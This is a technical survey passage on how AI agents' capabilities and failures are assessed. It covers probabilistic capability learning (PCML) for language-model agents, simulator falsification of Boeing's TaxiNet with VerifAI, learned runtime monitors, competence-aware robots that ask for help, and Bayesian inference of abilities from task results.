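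The alternative is to run each test many times and compare the pass rates. *AgentAssay* (2026) adds a sequential test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Without early stopping, a developer needs about 430 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 95 to 90 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Those runs cover only one task, and the developer has to test the new version after every update.

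## Assessing language-model agents that accept goals

A language-model agent usually takes a goal in words, such as "get the blue key", and works out its own steps. It has no fixed list of instructions for an assessor to test one by one, and two attempts at the same goal may end differently. iCaML can discover unlisted capabilities but assumes that outcomes never vary. QACE handles varying outcomes but must be given the names of the capabilities.

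Daniel Bramblett, Rushang Karia and colleagues address both problems in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (December 2025). Their method, Probabilistic Capability Model Learning (PCML), gives the agent a goal, records what happens, and learns the possible results and their probabilities. Language models control several of the agents in their experiments, whereas the experiments on iCaML and QACE used planners and hand-written policies.

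### Goals as tests

PCML calls the goal it gives the agent an intent. An intent is a change expressed in the user's vocabulary, such as "the kitchen is clean". Each intent has one capability, which covers whatever the agent does when it receives that intent, so its description includes failed attempts and side effects.

A capability's description is a set of rules, each with a condition and a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. The conditions can contain "or", unlike those in the interrogation algorithm's descriptions.

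The method works as follows:

1. Take a random walk in the simulator and translate each state into the user's predicates.
2. Turn each fact that became true or false in a single step into a candidate intent, and add the same intent for other objects of the same type. If a green door opened, "the blue door is open" also becomes a candidate.
3. Build two models from the data so far, one pessimistic and one optimistic.
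4. Search for a policy, which here assigns an intent to each state, that would lead the two models to different predictions.
5. Have the agent carry out the policy several times in the simulator, and add the results to the data.
6. Look for new intents in the results, rebuild both models and return to step 4.

Taking intents from observed changes avoids most goals that make no sense in the environment. Extending these intents to other objects can still produce goals that the agent cannot achieve, and later tests have to identify those. PCML also keeps finding intents throughout the assessment, so it depends less on its first recordings than iCaML does. But it never tests an intent if neither the relevant fact nor the same fact about a similar object changed in any run.

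### A vacuum robot and two models

Suppose a vacuum robot looks after a hall and a kitchen. The owner's vocabulary has three predicates: whether the robot is in the kitchen (otherwise it is in the hall), whether its battery is charged, and whether the kitchen is clean. The assessor gives the robot the intent "the kitchen is clean" four times, with these invented results:

| Attempt | State before | State after | Effect |
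|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hall, charged, kitchen dirty | Kitchen, charged, kitchen clean | Robot enters the kitchen and the kitchen becomes clean |
| 2 | Hall, charged, kitchen dirty | Kitchen, charged, kitchen clean | Same as attempt 1 |
| 3 | Hall, charged, kitchen dirty | Kitchen, flat, kitchen dirty | Robot enters the kitchen and the battery goes flat |
| 4 | Hall, flat, kitchen dirty | Hall, flat, kitchen dirty | None |

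PCML groups starting states by the set of effects it has observed in them, which here gives two groups of one state each. When the robot started in the hall with a charged battery, it cleaned the kitchen in two of three attempts and ran out of power in the other. When it started there with a flat battery, nothing happened.

The pessimistic model covers only the states already tried:

- If the robot is in the hall with a charged battery and the kitchen is dirty, it cleans the kitchen with probability 2/3 and runs out of power there with probability 1/3.
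- If the robot is in the hall with a flat battery and the kitchen is dirty, nothing changes.

The three predicates allow eight states, and this model has no rule for the other six.

The optimistic model has the same two rules, but extends each one to every state that the data do not assign to a different group. The first rule then applies everywhere except the hall with a flat battery and a dirty kitchen, and the second everywhere except the hall with a charged battery and a dirty kitchen. Both rules apply in the six untried states, so the model allows either result there.

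The third attempt left the robot in a dirty kitchen with a flat battery, an untried state. PCML could reach that state again with a policy that gives the robot the same intent in the hall and, if the battery runs out on the way, repeats the intent in the kitchen. If the robot never moves after the second request, PCML adds the state to the flat-battery group. The second pessimistic rule then covers a flat battery in the hall or kitchen (with the kitchen dirty in both cases), and the first optimistic rule covers one state fewer.

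### Soundness without generalisation

Bramblett and colleagues define soundness and completeness relative to a set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a starting state, a capability and a final state. A model is sound if every transition it allows is in that set, and complete if it allows every transition in the set. In the QACE proofs, the two terms instead describe how the learned model compares with what the agent can really do.

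The pessimistic model is both sound and complete in the new sense, and is in effect an organised record of the tests. A model that is sound with respect to *D* cannot generalise, because any prediction about an untried state, even a correct one, is a transition outside *D*. In the example, a sound model could not predict that the robot can clean the kitchen when it starts there with a charged battery.

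The optimistic model makes predictions about untried states, so it is complete but usually not sound. Bramblett and colleagues call it sound in their first theorem, but their proof shows that it is complete.

PCML uses the optimistic model to choose where the assessor tests next. It returns the pessimistic model to the user, on the grounds that this model is safer in unfamiliar states. The pessimistic model avoids the false confidence that comes from guessing, but the user learns nothing from it about states the assessor has not tried.

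### Finding a test on which the models disagree

Because the agent's outcomes vary, PCML keeps a probability distribution over the agent's possible states for each of the two models, rather than comparing a single predicted state from each. Choosing an intent updates both distributions, and PCML searches for a series of intents that increases the difference between them.

PCML measures the gap by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each state. The distance is 0 if their predictions are identical and reaches its maximum of 1 if, for example, one model predicts that the kitchen will certainly be clean and the other that it will certainly be dirty.

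The number of possible series is too large to check them all. PCML uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It simulates many series of intents and spends more of its simulations on those that look promising. At each state *s*, it picks the capability *c* with the highest score:

UCT(*s*, *c*) = Q(*s*, *c*) + κ √(ln N(*s*) / N(*s*, *c*))

Q is the current estimate of how much disagreement the capability leads to, N(*s*) is the number of visits to the state, and N(*s*, *c*) is the number of times the search has tried that capability there. The constant κ was √2 in the experiments. Suppose the search has visited a state 100 times. It has tried one capability 90 times and estimates its value at 0.3. It has tried another 10 times and estimates its value at 0.1. Their scores are about 0.62 and 1.06, so the search tries the second one next, even though its estimated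 value is lower.

The method has two versions: PCML-E keeps the exact distributions, while PCML-S follows one sampled state at a time. PCML-S counts a success whenever it reaches a state that one model allows and the other rules out. It can stop simulating there, because an agent that really reached such a state would refute one of the models.

After each query, PCML usually starts the next one from a state where the last one ended, and is more likely to choose states with little data. Suppose the last query ended in three states with 9, 4 and 0 recorded transitions. PCML gives them weights of 1, 6 and 10, so the state with no data has a 59 per cent chance of being chosen. If the runs have moved too far from the simulator's reset state, PCML returns to it.

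Both models use the same data for any state the assessor has already tried, so they agree there. The search therefore gains nothing by returning to those states, and it does not aim to refine known probabilities or find rarer outcomes there. In the experiments, each query consisted of 25 runs, which would miss an outcome with a 5 per cent probability 28 per cent of the time.

### Convergence and its conditions

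Bramblett and colleagues prove that the variational distance between the learned model and the true one falls to zero as the number of samples approaches infinity, under three conditions. The user's predicates and a finite set of objects must be able to express the agent's true behaviour, the data must include every possible transition, and PCML must sample each capability repeatedly in each state. As with QACE, the theorem does not give the size of the error after a finite number of tests.

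The proof uses a separate probability estimate for each state, but each rule in the model has one set of probabilities for all the states in its group. If states are grouped only by the set of effects, a group can contain states with different success rates, and pooling their results causes the same problem as in QACE.

Other theorems cover when the pessimistic and optimistic models coincide. Some finite set of transitions would always make them coincide, since there are finitely many states and capabilities. If they coincide and the assessor has seen every possible effect of every capability in every state, both equal the true model.

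Agreement between the models is not enough reason to stop testing. An assessor might try to open the door in every possible state and happen never to see the game end. Both models would then omit that outcome, so they would agree and both be wrong. The statement of the last theorem omits the condition that every effect has been seen, but its proof begins by assuming that the data contain every possible transition.

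Reaching agreement between the models also takes many tests, because they differ on any possible state in which the assessor has not yet tried the capability. The vacuum robot has only eight states, but ten yes-or-no facts allow up to 1,024, and the assessor would have to test each capability in every one that can occur. In practice, PCML stopped when 20 queries in a row had added nothing new, or when time ran out.

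### Eight test environments

The experiments covered eight environments. The random explorer in the last column used the same learning method as PCML but chose series of 30 intents at random, so the comparison isolates the value of choosing tests deliberately.

| Environment | Agent | Result compared with random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, a 7 × 7 grid with two locked doors, a key and lava | GPT-4.1-mini, a language model | About 60 per cent lower variational distance |
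| SayCan, a simulated robot with an arm, four blocks and a cup | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model that chooses among the robot's skills | About 20 per cent lower |
| Rendered Blocksworld, three blocks shown in a picture | Phi-4-multimodal-instruct, a vision-language model | Early lead, then a plateau |
| Overcooked, a cooking game | A policy trained by reinforcement learning | About 60 per cent lower |
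| Blocksworld with uncertain outcomes | LAO*, a planning algorithm | Same accuracy with one-nineteenth of the attempts |
| Tireworld, driving with frequent flat tyres | Apparently LAO* | Lower distance, reached sooner |
| Probabilistic Elevators | Apparently LAO* | Early lead, then a plateau |
| First Responders | Not clearly identified | Lower; the random explorer's distance stayed above 0.6 |

The figure for Overcooked comes from PCML-E, while those for MiniGrid and SayCan come from PCML-S, which usually did better. In Overcooked, the simulated series shared few states, so sampling saved little work.

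Random tests can easily miss some behaviour. Several transitions in First Responders occur only after a particular series of intents. PCML found these transitions consistently, but the random explorer did not. PCML had a smaller advantage with the SayCan robot, whose erratic behaviour made each query less informative. Bramblett and colleagues did not compare PCML with QACE, GLIB or any other established method.

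The percentages are relative to the random explorer, so they are evidence that choosing the tests helped, but not that the final models were accurate. A 60 per cent reduction could take the distance from 0.5 to 0.2 or from 0.05 to 0.02, and a user would trust the second model far more.

### Measuring accuracy without a correct model

A language-model agent has no hidden PDDL file against which to check the result. Bramblett and colleagues therefore compared each learned model with fresh behaviour. They gave the agent 1,000 series of 10 to 30 intents, ran the same series through the learned model, and compared how often each transition occurred:

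VD = (1/|*T*|) Σ |N_A(*s*, *c*, *s′*)/N_A(*s*, *c*) − N_M(*s*, *c*, *s′*)/N_M(*s*, *c*)|

N_A counts the agent's transitions, N_M counts the transitions the model predicted, and *T* is the set of all transitions in either. This is an advance for assessors because it works for any agent they can run repeatedly. As in the comparison of QACE with GLIB, even a perfect model scores slightly above zero.

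The score covers only part of the description. Before calculating it, Bramblett and colleagues removed every rule under which the agent never achieved its intent, and every capability they had never seen succeed. They wanted to focus on goals the agent can achieve. For the vacuum robot, this would remove the rule about the flat battery. But a user also needs to know when a request is sure to fail and what damage the attempt may do, and the published distances do not test those parts of the description.

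The method also needs a lot of data. A policy could contain up to 20 intents, so the 25 runs of one query could require up to 500 attempts by the agent. Learning stops after 20 unproductive queries, which could take up to 10,000 attempts. Each attempt by a language-model agent may involve many calls to the model. Bramblett and colleagues limited learning to 12 hours for MiniGrid, 3 hours for Overcooked and two days for the other environments. They repeated it five times for MiniGrid, SayCan and Overcooked, and ten times for the rest.

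### Gaps a user would not expect

The learned descriptions revealed some surprising weaknesses. In MiniGrid, the vocabulary gives positions by quadrant, and the blue key is in the south-west. The agent got the key 80 per cent of the time when it started in the north-west, but failed when it started near the key in the south-west. An average success rate over all starting points would have hidden this difference.

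The same agent reached the north-west quadrant in only 10 per cent of attempts. On the way, it tended to pick up a key it didn't need and open a door that wasn't blocking it. A test that measured only success would not record these side effects.

The SayCan robot put the green block on the yellow one in about 6 per cent of attempts. In 40 per cent it picked up the whole tower, and in others it knocked blocks down or unstacked them. Bramblett and colleagues trace part of the problem to the robot's object detector, which often mistook the yellow block for the green one when the two were close together. A designer could use that finding to repair the robot.

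When asked to place block A, the planning agent in Blocksworld always put it on block C if C was clear, and otherwise on B. Both placements satisfied the request, but the agent's tie-breaking method favoured C. A user who read only this description might conclude that the agent cannot put A on B while C is clear, although it might do so if asked directly. PCML records what the agent does when given an intent, and Bramblett and colleagues leave open how to distinguish such preferences from real limits.

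Some of the apparent randomness may come from what the vocabulary leaves out. A quadrant contains several cells, and the agent may always succeed from some of them and always fail from others. PCML would then record a success rate between 0 and 100 per cent that depends on which cells the tests happened to start in. The unrecorded water level in the household robot's jug would have the same effect.

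### Descriptions that apply to one object at a time

PCML's descriptions refer to specific objects, whereas those of the earlier methods have placeholders that different objects can fill. What PCML learns about the blue key in one quadrant applies only to that key and that quadrant.

Bramblett and colleagues tried to generalise over objects in an earlier version, but the resulting models had poor accuracy. The MiniGrid agent could pick up the key from some quadrants but not others, even when the connections between the quadrants were the same. No general rule in the user's vocabulary described this behaviour correctly.

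This is perhaps the most important result for extending capability assessment to language-model agents. A planning program treats two similar doors alike because it applies the same rules to both, but a language model may treat them differently, in which case the assessor has to test every object separately. The evidence comes mainly from one small agent in one grid, and a different vocabulary might have revealed a pattern, so it does not establish that language-model agents as a class are hard to describe in general terms.

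The tested agents are also weak by the standards of 2026. *WorldLeague* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) compared 13 AI systems on 60 simulated robot tasks, and the best, Claude Fable 5.2, fully achieved 13 of the goals. The particular failures of GPT-4.1-mini or an eight-billion-parameter Llama model are weak evidence of how a system of that kind would fail. But even the best system did not fully achieve most of the goals, so users still need a description of where it succeeds.

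Results for one language model may not apply to another in the same software. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compares four models, six ways of prompting them and three agent designs in 1,800 episodes, and checks the results formally. Success varied more between the models than between the prompts or the designs. Old capability descriptions are therefore likely to be unreliable after a developer replaces the language model inside an agent, even if nothing else has changed.

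### Conditions that PCML still needs

PCML removes the need for a list of capabilities and for fixed outcomes, but keeps several other requirements:

- Someone has to supply the abstraction function. In the SayCan experiment, the assessor used the same one that described the scene to the robot's controller, which an outside assessor might not have.
- The simulator must be able to return to an earlier state, because all 25 runs of a query start from the same one. An agent that sends emails would need a test mailbox that the assessor can restore after each run.
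- The assessor must be able to observe every relevant fact. PCML records a misread state as a real outcome.
- The objects and predicates must form a finite set that is fixed in advance.
- In the experiments, each intent was a single fact. A request such as "clean the kitchen and return to the charger" combines several, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

The agent must also be stationary. Bramblett and colleagues do not list this as an assumption, but they define the agent's behaviour by a fixed probability distribution, and the convergence proof treats repeated attempts as samples from it. Updating the language model during the assessment would break this condition, and an agent with a memory might break it too. An agent that remembers the first 19 intents in a series may respond to the twentieth differently from one that has just started, although the user's predicates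 describe the same state.

A planner receives its goal as a formal expression, whereas the MiniGrid language-model agent receives it in a prompt. The experiments did not vary how the goal was worded, so the learned probabilities may not hold for a user who words the same request differently.

### Related work in 2026

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of PCML. In June 2026, one author's web page still listed *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* as a preprint.

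*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, learns descriptions of language-model agents from recordings alone. It starts with 20 runs of an agent on one task. A language model sorts the agent's actions and its environment's replies into categories, merges categories that mean the same thing, and labels every step. A learning algorithm then merges points in different runs after which the agent tends to behave the same way. The result is a Markov chain, a diagram of states with a probability on each link between them.

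ATLAS does not need a user to supply a vocabulary or a programmer to write an abstraction function. It can also infer hidden differences between moments that look alike but lead to different behaviour later. PCML cannot, because it groups states only by the user's predicates. However, ATLAS's categories come from the language model, so they may not match the distinctions that matter to a user.

The method sends no queries, so its diagrams give no information about goals that nobody set. To test the diagrams, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues turned them into advice for a smaller language model attempting 12 computer-security exercises. That model succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts without advice, 17 of 60 with the best of four kinds of advice, and 1 of 60 with another kind. The diagrams evidently contain useful information about how to do the task, but the experiment does not measure how accurately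 they predict the original agent's behaviour.

*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* presents OHCAM, a method that addresses errors in perception. Its main example is a robot that wipes plates. A clean sponge cleans the plate, a dirty one makes it worse, and a drinks can on the plate falls off. OHCAM keeps several hypotheses about such effects and chooses actions for which their predictions differ. Each wrong prediction multiplies a hypothesis's likelihood by a number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.1, one misread state makes the true hypothesis ten times less likely but does not eliminate it, and later observations can restore it. Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian developed OHCAM and also tried it on two tasks with a real robot arm.

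OHCAM learns the effects of individual actions, not of goals, and assumes those effects are deterministic. It therefore treats an unusual observation as a probable mistake, while PCML treats it as something the agent can do. If a camera reports once in 100 attempts that a plate has fallen, PCML adds a 1 per cent risk to the description and OHCAM largely ignores the report. Anyone assessing a real robot would need to know how often the camera is wrong before choosing between the two methods.

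## Predicting success or failure without modelling behaviour

A capability model predicts the state an agent will leave behind. Sometimes a user only needs to know whether the agent will succeed or when it becomes dangerous. To predict danger, researchers in formal methods search a simulator for situations in which a system breaks a safety rule, then train a monitor to recognise such situations while the system runs. Researchers in robotics and AI evaluation estimate the chance of success from the features of a task or from earlier results.

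### Searching a simulator for failures

Falsification is a systematic search for a situation in which a system violates a stated property. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, present a toolkit for doing this with systems that contain machine-learned parts. The user has to supply three things:

- a simulator that can run the system, including its code and a model of the machine it controls
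- a model of the environment
- the property to check.

Conventional verification requires much the same items, but VerifAI only runs the system and monitors the result, so the code can be anything executable, including a neural network that nobody can analyse directly.

Users can describe the environment in Scenic, a programming language for scenes that vary at random. Each run of a Scenic program produces one specific scene. One program by Dreossi and colleagues recreates a real accident with a self-driving car. It places one car where it blocks the driver's view and a second car 5 to 8 metres behind the first. Scenic describes scenes by features such as positions, colours and weather. These features are far fewer than the pixels in a camera image, and a person can understand any failure that the search finds.

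VerifAI can draw scenes at random or space them evenly. It also has active samplers, which use the results of earlier runs to choose scenes more likely to cause a failure. In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and traffic cones. The search could vary the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the car's neural network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

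A tester would probably not think to try an orange car, but the search could find it only because someone had included colour as a feature. *VERIFAI* mainly described the starting scene. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) added scenes in which other road users react to events, and *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) extended the approach from simulation to real vehicles.

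### A property and its robustness score

The most detailed case study is of TaxiNet, an experimental system Boeing built to steer an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing films the view ahead. A neural network uses each image to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and its angle to it, and a conventional controller steers using those estimates. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested the system in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*.

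Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In Metric Temporal Logic, a notation for properties that involve time, this is □(CTE ≤ 1.5). The box means "at every moment", and CTE is the cross-track error, the distance from the centreline in metres. In many tests the plane started up to 8 metres off the line, so Fremont and colleagues used a weaker property:

◇[0,10] □(CTE ≤ 1.5)

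The diamond means "at some moment in the first 10 seconds". The plane must get within 1.5 metres by then and stay there until the run ends at 30 seconds.

A simple pass or fail gives an active sampler little to work with, because a near miss counts the same as a perfect run. VerifAI therefore computes a robustness score, ρ, which is positive when the run satisfies the property and negative when it does not. (A score of exactly zero is the borderline.) Under the standard definition, the score for this property is:

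ρ = max over *t* from 0 to 10 of [ min over *u* from *t* to 30 of (1.5 − CTE(*u*)) ]

The inner part finds the worst margin from each possible moment *t* onward. The outer part picks the *t* for which that worst margin is most favourable. Here the 10-second mark is always the best choice or tied for best, because a later *t* leaves fewer moments that could lower the worst margin.

The table shows three invented runs, with the distance from the centreline at seven moments. For simplicity, these readings stand for the whole run.

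| Run | 0 s | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s | 20 s | 25 s | 30 s | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| C | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 23.0 | 31.5 | −30.0 |

In run A, the largest distance from 10 seconds onwards is 1.2 metres, so the plane passes with 0.3 metres to spare. Run B fails because the plane drifts to 1.9 metres at 20 seconds. In run C, the plane leaves the runway. From run A alone, an active sampler would have evidence that a slightly harder scene might cause a failure, and would test such a scene next.

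The score covers only what the property mentions. A plane that followed the centreline into a parked truck would score well.

### What the search found in TaxiNet

Boeing did not tell the testers which images it had used to train TaxiNet, so they had to find the gaps themselves. Their Scenic program varied six features: the plane's position along and across the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. They ran more than 4,000 random scenes in a flight simulator. TaxiNet satisfied the weaker property in 55.2 per cent of them and left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

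Fremont and colleagues then plotted the score against each feature. TaxiNet failed consistently in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway when it started 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. Those runs scored about −30.

The plane's performance on clear afternoons was erratic, even though the images were bright. The testers noticed that the plane's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and suspected that it caused errors in the network's estimate of the plane's position. They repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic results disappeared. In another check, they gave the controller the plane's true position instead of the estimate. The plane then passed in the scenes where it had failed, so the fault was in the network, not the steering.

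They used the same Scenic program to produce new training images:

| Version of TaxiNet | Satisfied the property | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spaced scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes from the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version still drifted several metres at the intersection and did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Adding intersection images to an already retrained network was worse still, lowering its success rate from 82 to 73 per cent. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14 per cent failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody meant to deploy.

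These percentages depend on the Scenic program as well as the plane. The program made all starting positions within 8 metres of the centreline equally likely, and all headings within 30 degrees of it. If real planes usually start near the centreline, the original TaxiNet may succeed more than 55 per cent of the time. The percentage is even less informative with an active sampler, which favours conditions likely to cause failure. After about 1,200 runs on one of the retrained networks, one such sampler was choosing starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 metres about 79 per cent of the time.

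### Learning when to trust a component

If engineers can't remove every failure, they can try to keep the system out of the conditions that cause failures. The conditions in which a component is safe to use are called its operational design domain. A designer can write these down for a simple machine, but nobody knows them in full for a neural network. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) therefore learn them from simulations.

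The result is a runtime monitor, a small program that watches the surroundings and warns when the component is about to become unreliable. Building one takes four steps:

1. Run many simulated scenes and record whether the system keeps to its property.
2. Keep only information that the real system can observe reliably. For TaxiNet this includes the weather and the time, but preferably not the camera images, which are what confuses the network.
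3. Cut the recordings into short stretches and label each one by what happened afterwards, so that the monitor learns to warn in advance.
4. Train a classifier on the labelled stretches.

Torfah and colleagues used 500 simulations of TaxiNet and a limit of 2.5 metres. A stretch counted as safe if the plane stayed within that limit in at least 8 of the 10 time steps that began 5 steps later. The classifier was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that an engineer can read and check. They weighted the training to reduce missed dangers, even if that meant more false alarms.

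When the monitor raises an alarm, control passes to a simpler backup that engineers can trust. For TaxiNet, the backup was a stand-in for a human pilot. This arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, lets the aircraft use the neural network most of the time without depending on it in bad conditions.

Torfah and colleagues' first monitor used the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised alarms mostly on clear afternoons, which agrees with the shadow problem that Fremont and colleagues had found by hand. Even so, the plane often left the centreline near the markers 1,000 feet down the runway, where long black skid marks cover the white line. The monitor had no information about skid marks, so Torfah and colleagues added it, along with a memory of ten time steps. The new monitor handed over control after the plane had driven across skid marks for a while.

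In the earlier study, Fremont and colleagues put one tyre mark on the runway, found that it had a negligible effect, and removed the feature. A long stretch of marks turned out to matter. This omission is the same weakness as a missing predicate in a capability model, and more simulations would not have corrected it.

The TaxiNet monitors come with example runs but no error rates. In theory, a monitor of this type will probably be right in most situations if it has enough training data and the real situations resemble the simulated ones. Torfah and colleagues say that an engineer cannot easily write the Scenic program when the objects around a system are largely unknown, and they call work on this problem "very preliminary". A household robot faces this problem in a new kitchen.

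### Monitors in 2025 and 2026

Newer monitors estimate how likely a violation is, which lets the engineer choose when to raise the alarm. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden Markov model, which describes how a system moves between states that the monitor cannot observe directly. In the main example, a plane is landing while vehicles cross the runway, and the monitor has only uncertain camera data on where the vehicles are.

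Their model gives each transition a range of probabilities, which starts wide and narrows as data arrive. For example, a range might start at 0.01 to 0.99, with the weight of 10 observations. If the simulator then visits a state 90 times and a vehicle turns onto the runway on 9 of those visits, the lower limit becomes (10 × 0.01 + 9)/100, or 0.091, and the upper limit becomes (10 × 0.99 + 9)/100, or 0.189. The monitor computes the highest risk that fits the ranges, so its estimates are most conservative where it has the least data. QACE and PCML report a single estimate for each probability, so they lack this safeguard when an outcome is rare.

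This caution worked on the smaller tests. In a test with two robots, a monitor that used single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, while one that used ranges almost always overestimated it. Monitors trained directly on the observations, without a model of the system, were much less accurate.

The method worked poorly on larger problems. On a landing scenario with 10,760 states, every monitor was far from the best possible one, and a version with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. The proof that the probabilities converge assumes that the engineer knows the system's states and which transitions between them are possible.

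The monitor in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2025) predicts a system's future states from its past ones. It requires no knowledge of how the system or its controller works, but it must observe the states. *ScenicProver* (2025) extends the Scenic line of work from finding failures to verifying systems probabilistically, one component at a time. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) addresses how to find a system's safe conditions when no designer has listed them.

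*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, applies operating domains to language-model agents. The domain depends on what an agent is permitted to do as well as what it is physically able to do. For example, a robot might be able to drive down a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when the hospital forbids it. Once an agent leaves its domain, all the guarantees that depend on that domain no longer hold. For an agent that accepts any request, the hard part would be defining the domain.

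### Robots that learn when to ask for help

A robot can also learn its limits from the people who work with it. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a robot that decides, for each action, how much human involvement it needs. It has four levels of autonomy:

- no autonomy: a person does it
- verified: the robot asks for approval first
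- supervised: the robot acts while a person watches and can take over
- unsupervised: nobody is involved.

The designer supplies a planning model of the environment, a list of the levels of autonomy allowed in each situation, and the effort each kind of human help requires. The robot records each approval, refusal and takeover, and uses these records to predict how people will respond in similar situations. It then plans how to reach its goal with the least effort, including human effort. The plan gives an action and a level of autonomy for every state.

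Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a road. Asking for approval takes 3 minutes of a person's time, and the person always agrees. Supervision takes 1 minute, plus 10 more if the person has to take over. With no data, the robot might assume a 50 per cent chance of a takeover. Supervision would then take 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 minutes on average, so the robot asks for approval. If it learns that people take over only 5 per cent of the time, the average falls to 1.5 minutes and the robot switches to supervision.

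The robot cannot learn this without trying the supervised level, which could be dangerous. Basich and colleagues therefore require it to get a person's permission before it tries a level that its current rules forbid. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) keeps this restriction, so no plan can include a forbidden level.

Basich and colleagues tested the approach on simulated delivery and driving tasks and also integrated it with a prototype self-driving vehicle. An advantage is that the robot learns in the place where it works and continues to learn after deployment. But it learns about its competence only through human reactions, so it will seem less able than it is if a nervous supervisor takes over too often and, more dangerously, more able than it is if the supervisor isn't paying attention. The method also requires a finite model of the robot's states and actions, so it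 adjusts how the robot does known work but does not show what the robot could do with an unfamiliar request.

### Machine self-confidence

Another approach is for the system to assess its own decision-making. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) proposes this for agents that plan with a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices with uncertain results. The system examines its own planning problem and produces separate scores, including one for the difficulty of the task and one for the quality of the planning algorithm. A delivery truck could then report whether its confidence is low because the route is hard or because it has had too little time to find a good plan. Its operator would cancel the trip in the first case and give it more time to plan in the second.

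*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) scores a system's confidence on a scale from no confidence, where some part of the task is outside the system's competence, to complete confidence. In an earlier approach, experts had to assign a confidence value to every situation in advance. The newer framework computes the scores automatically, so it can rate tasks the experts did not foresee.

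*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2024) discusses a score for past experience. The score can draw on related tasks and other agents' records, and it can correct the system's confidence when the world contains something the designers left out of the model.

Such a correction matters because a system's mistakes carry over into its self-assessment. If the truck's map doesn't show that a road is flooded, its planner may choose a route through the water and report high confidence. Past experience helps only after some truck has encountered the flood. The method also needs access to the system's planner, so an outside assessor cannot apply it to a black-box agent and must trust the manufacturer to have implemented it honestly.

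### Inferring abilities from successes and failures

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) infers an agent's capabilities using only a record of which tasks it passed and failed and a description of each task. Suppose an agent fails to find a reward hidden behind a wall. It may have forgotten where the reward was, been unable to get there, or not understood that objects still exist when hidden. If it passes other tests of memory and navigation, the third explanation becomes more likely.

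Burden and colleagues carry out this reasoning with a measurement layout, a network of equations drawn up by an expert. The layout connects the demands of each task, such as the distance to the reward, to the abilities needed to meet them. A statistical program then estimates the abilities that best explain the results, with a margin of uncertainty for each. The output is a profile of abilities, biases and unexplained noise, which the same equations can use to predict the chance of success on a new task.

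Their first experiment used results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents look for rewards in a simulated arena. They analysed 68 agents on 69 simple tasks and estimated each agent's navigation and vision abilities. An agent called Juohmaru, which passed 54 per cent of the tasks, scored 2.50 out of 5.3 for navigation and 0.92 out of 1.9 for vision.

In a simplified version of the layout, the chance of managing each part of a task is a logistic function of the margin between ability and demand, 1/(1 + e^−(ability − demand)). For a distant reward with a navigation demand of 3.5, Juohmaru's margin is −1, which gives a chance of 0.27. If the reward is fairly easy to see, with a visual demand of 0.42, the margin is 0.5, which gives 0.62. The agent needs both abilities, so its predicted chance of success is 0.27 × 0.62, or about 17 per cent. For a reward of the same size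 at a distance of 1.0, the predicted chance is about 51 per cent. The agent's average of 54 per cent would be far too high a prediction for the distant reward.

To test such predictions, Burden and colleagues held back a fifth of the tasks and compared the layout with a forecast that always used the agent's average success rate. They measured error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). The layout had a lower error for agents that passed between 20 and 70 per cent of the tasks. For agents that nearly always passed or nearly always failed, the average already predicted results well.

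Nobody knew the true abilities of the competition agents, so one team of researchers invented 30 artificial agents with known abilities, and another team tried to infer those abilities from the agents' results on tests of object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist. The second team described about 75 per cent of the agents correctly. It was good at finding a single weakness in an otherwise able agent, but it missed the "fraudsters", which passed by using a trick such as going to the place where the reward was last visible.

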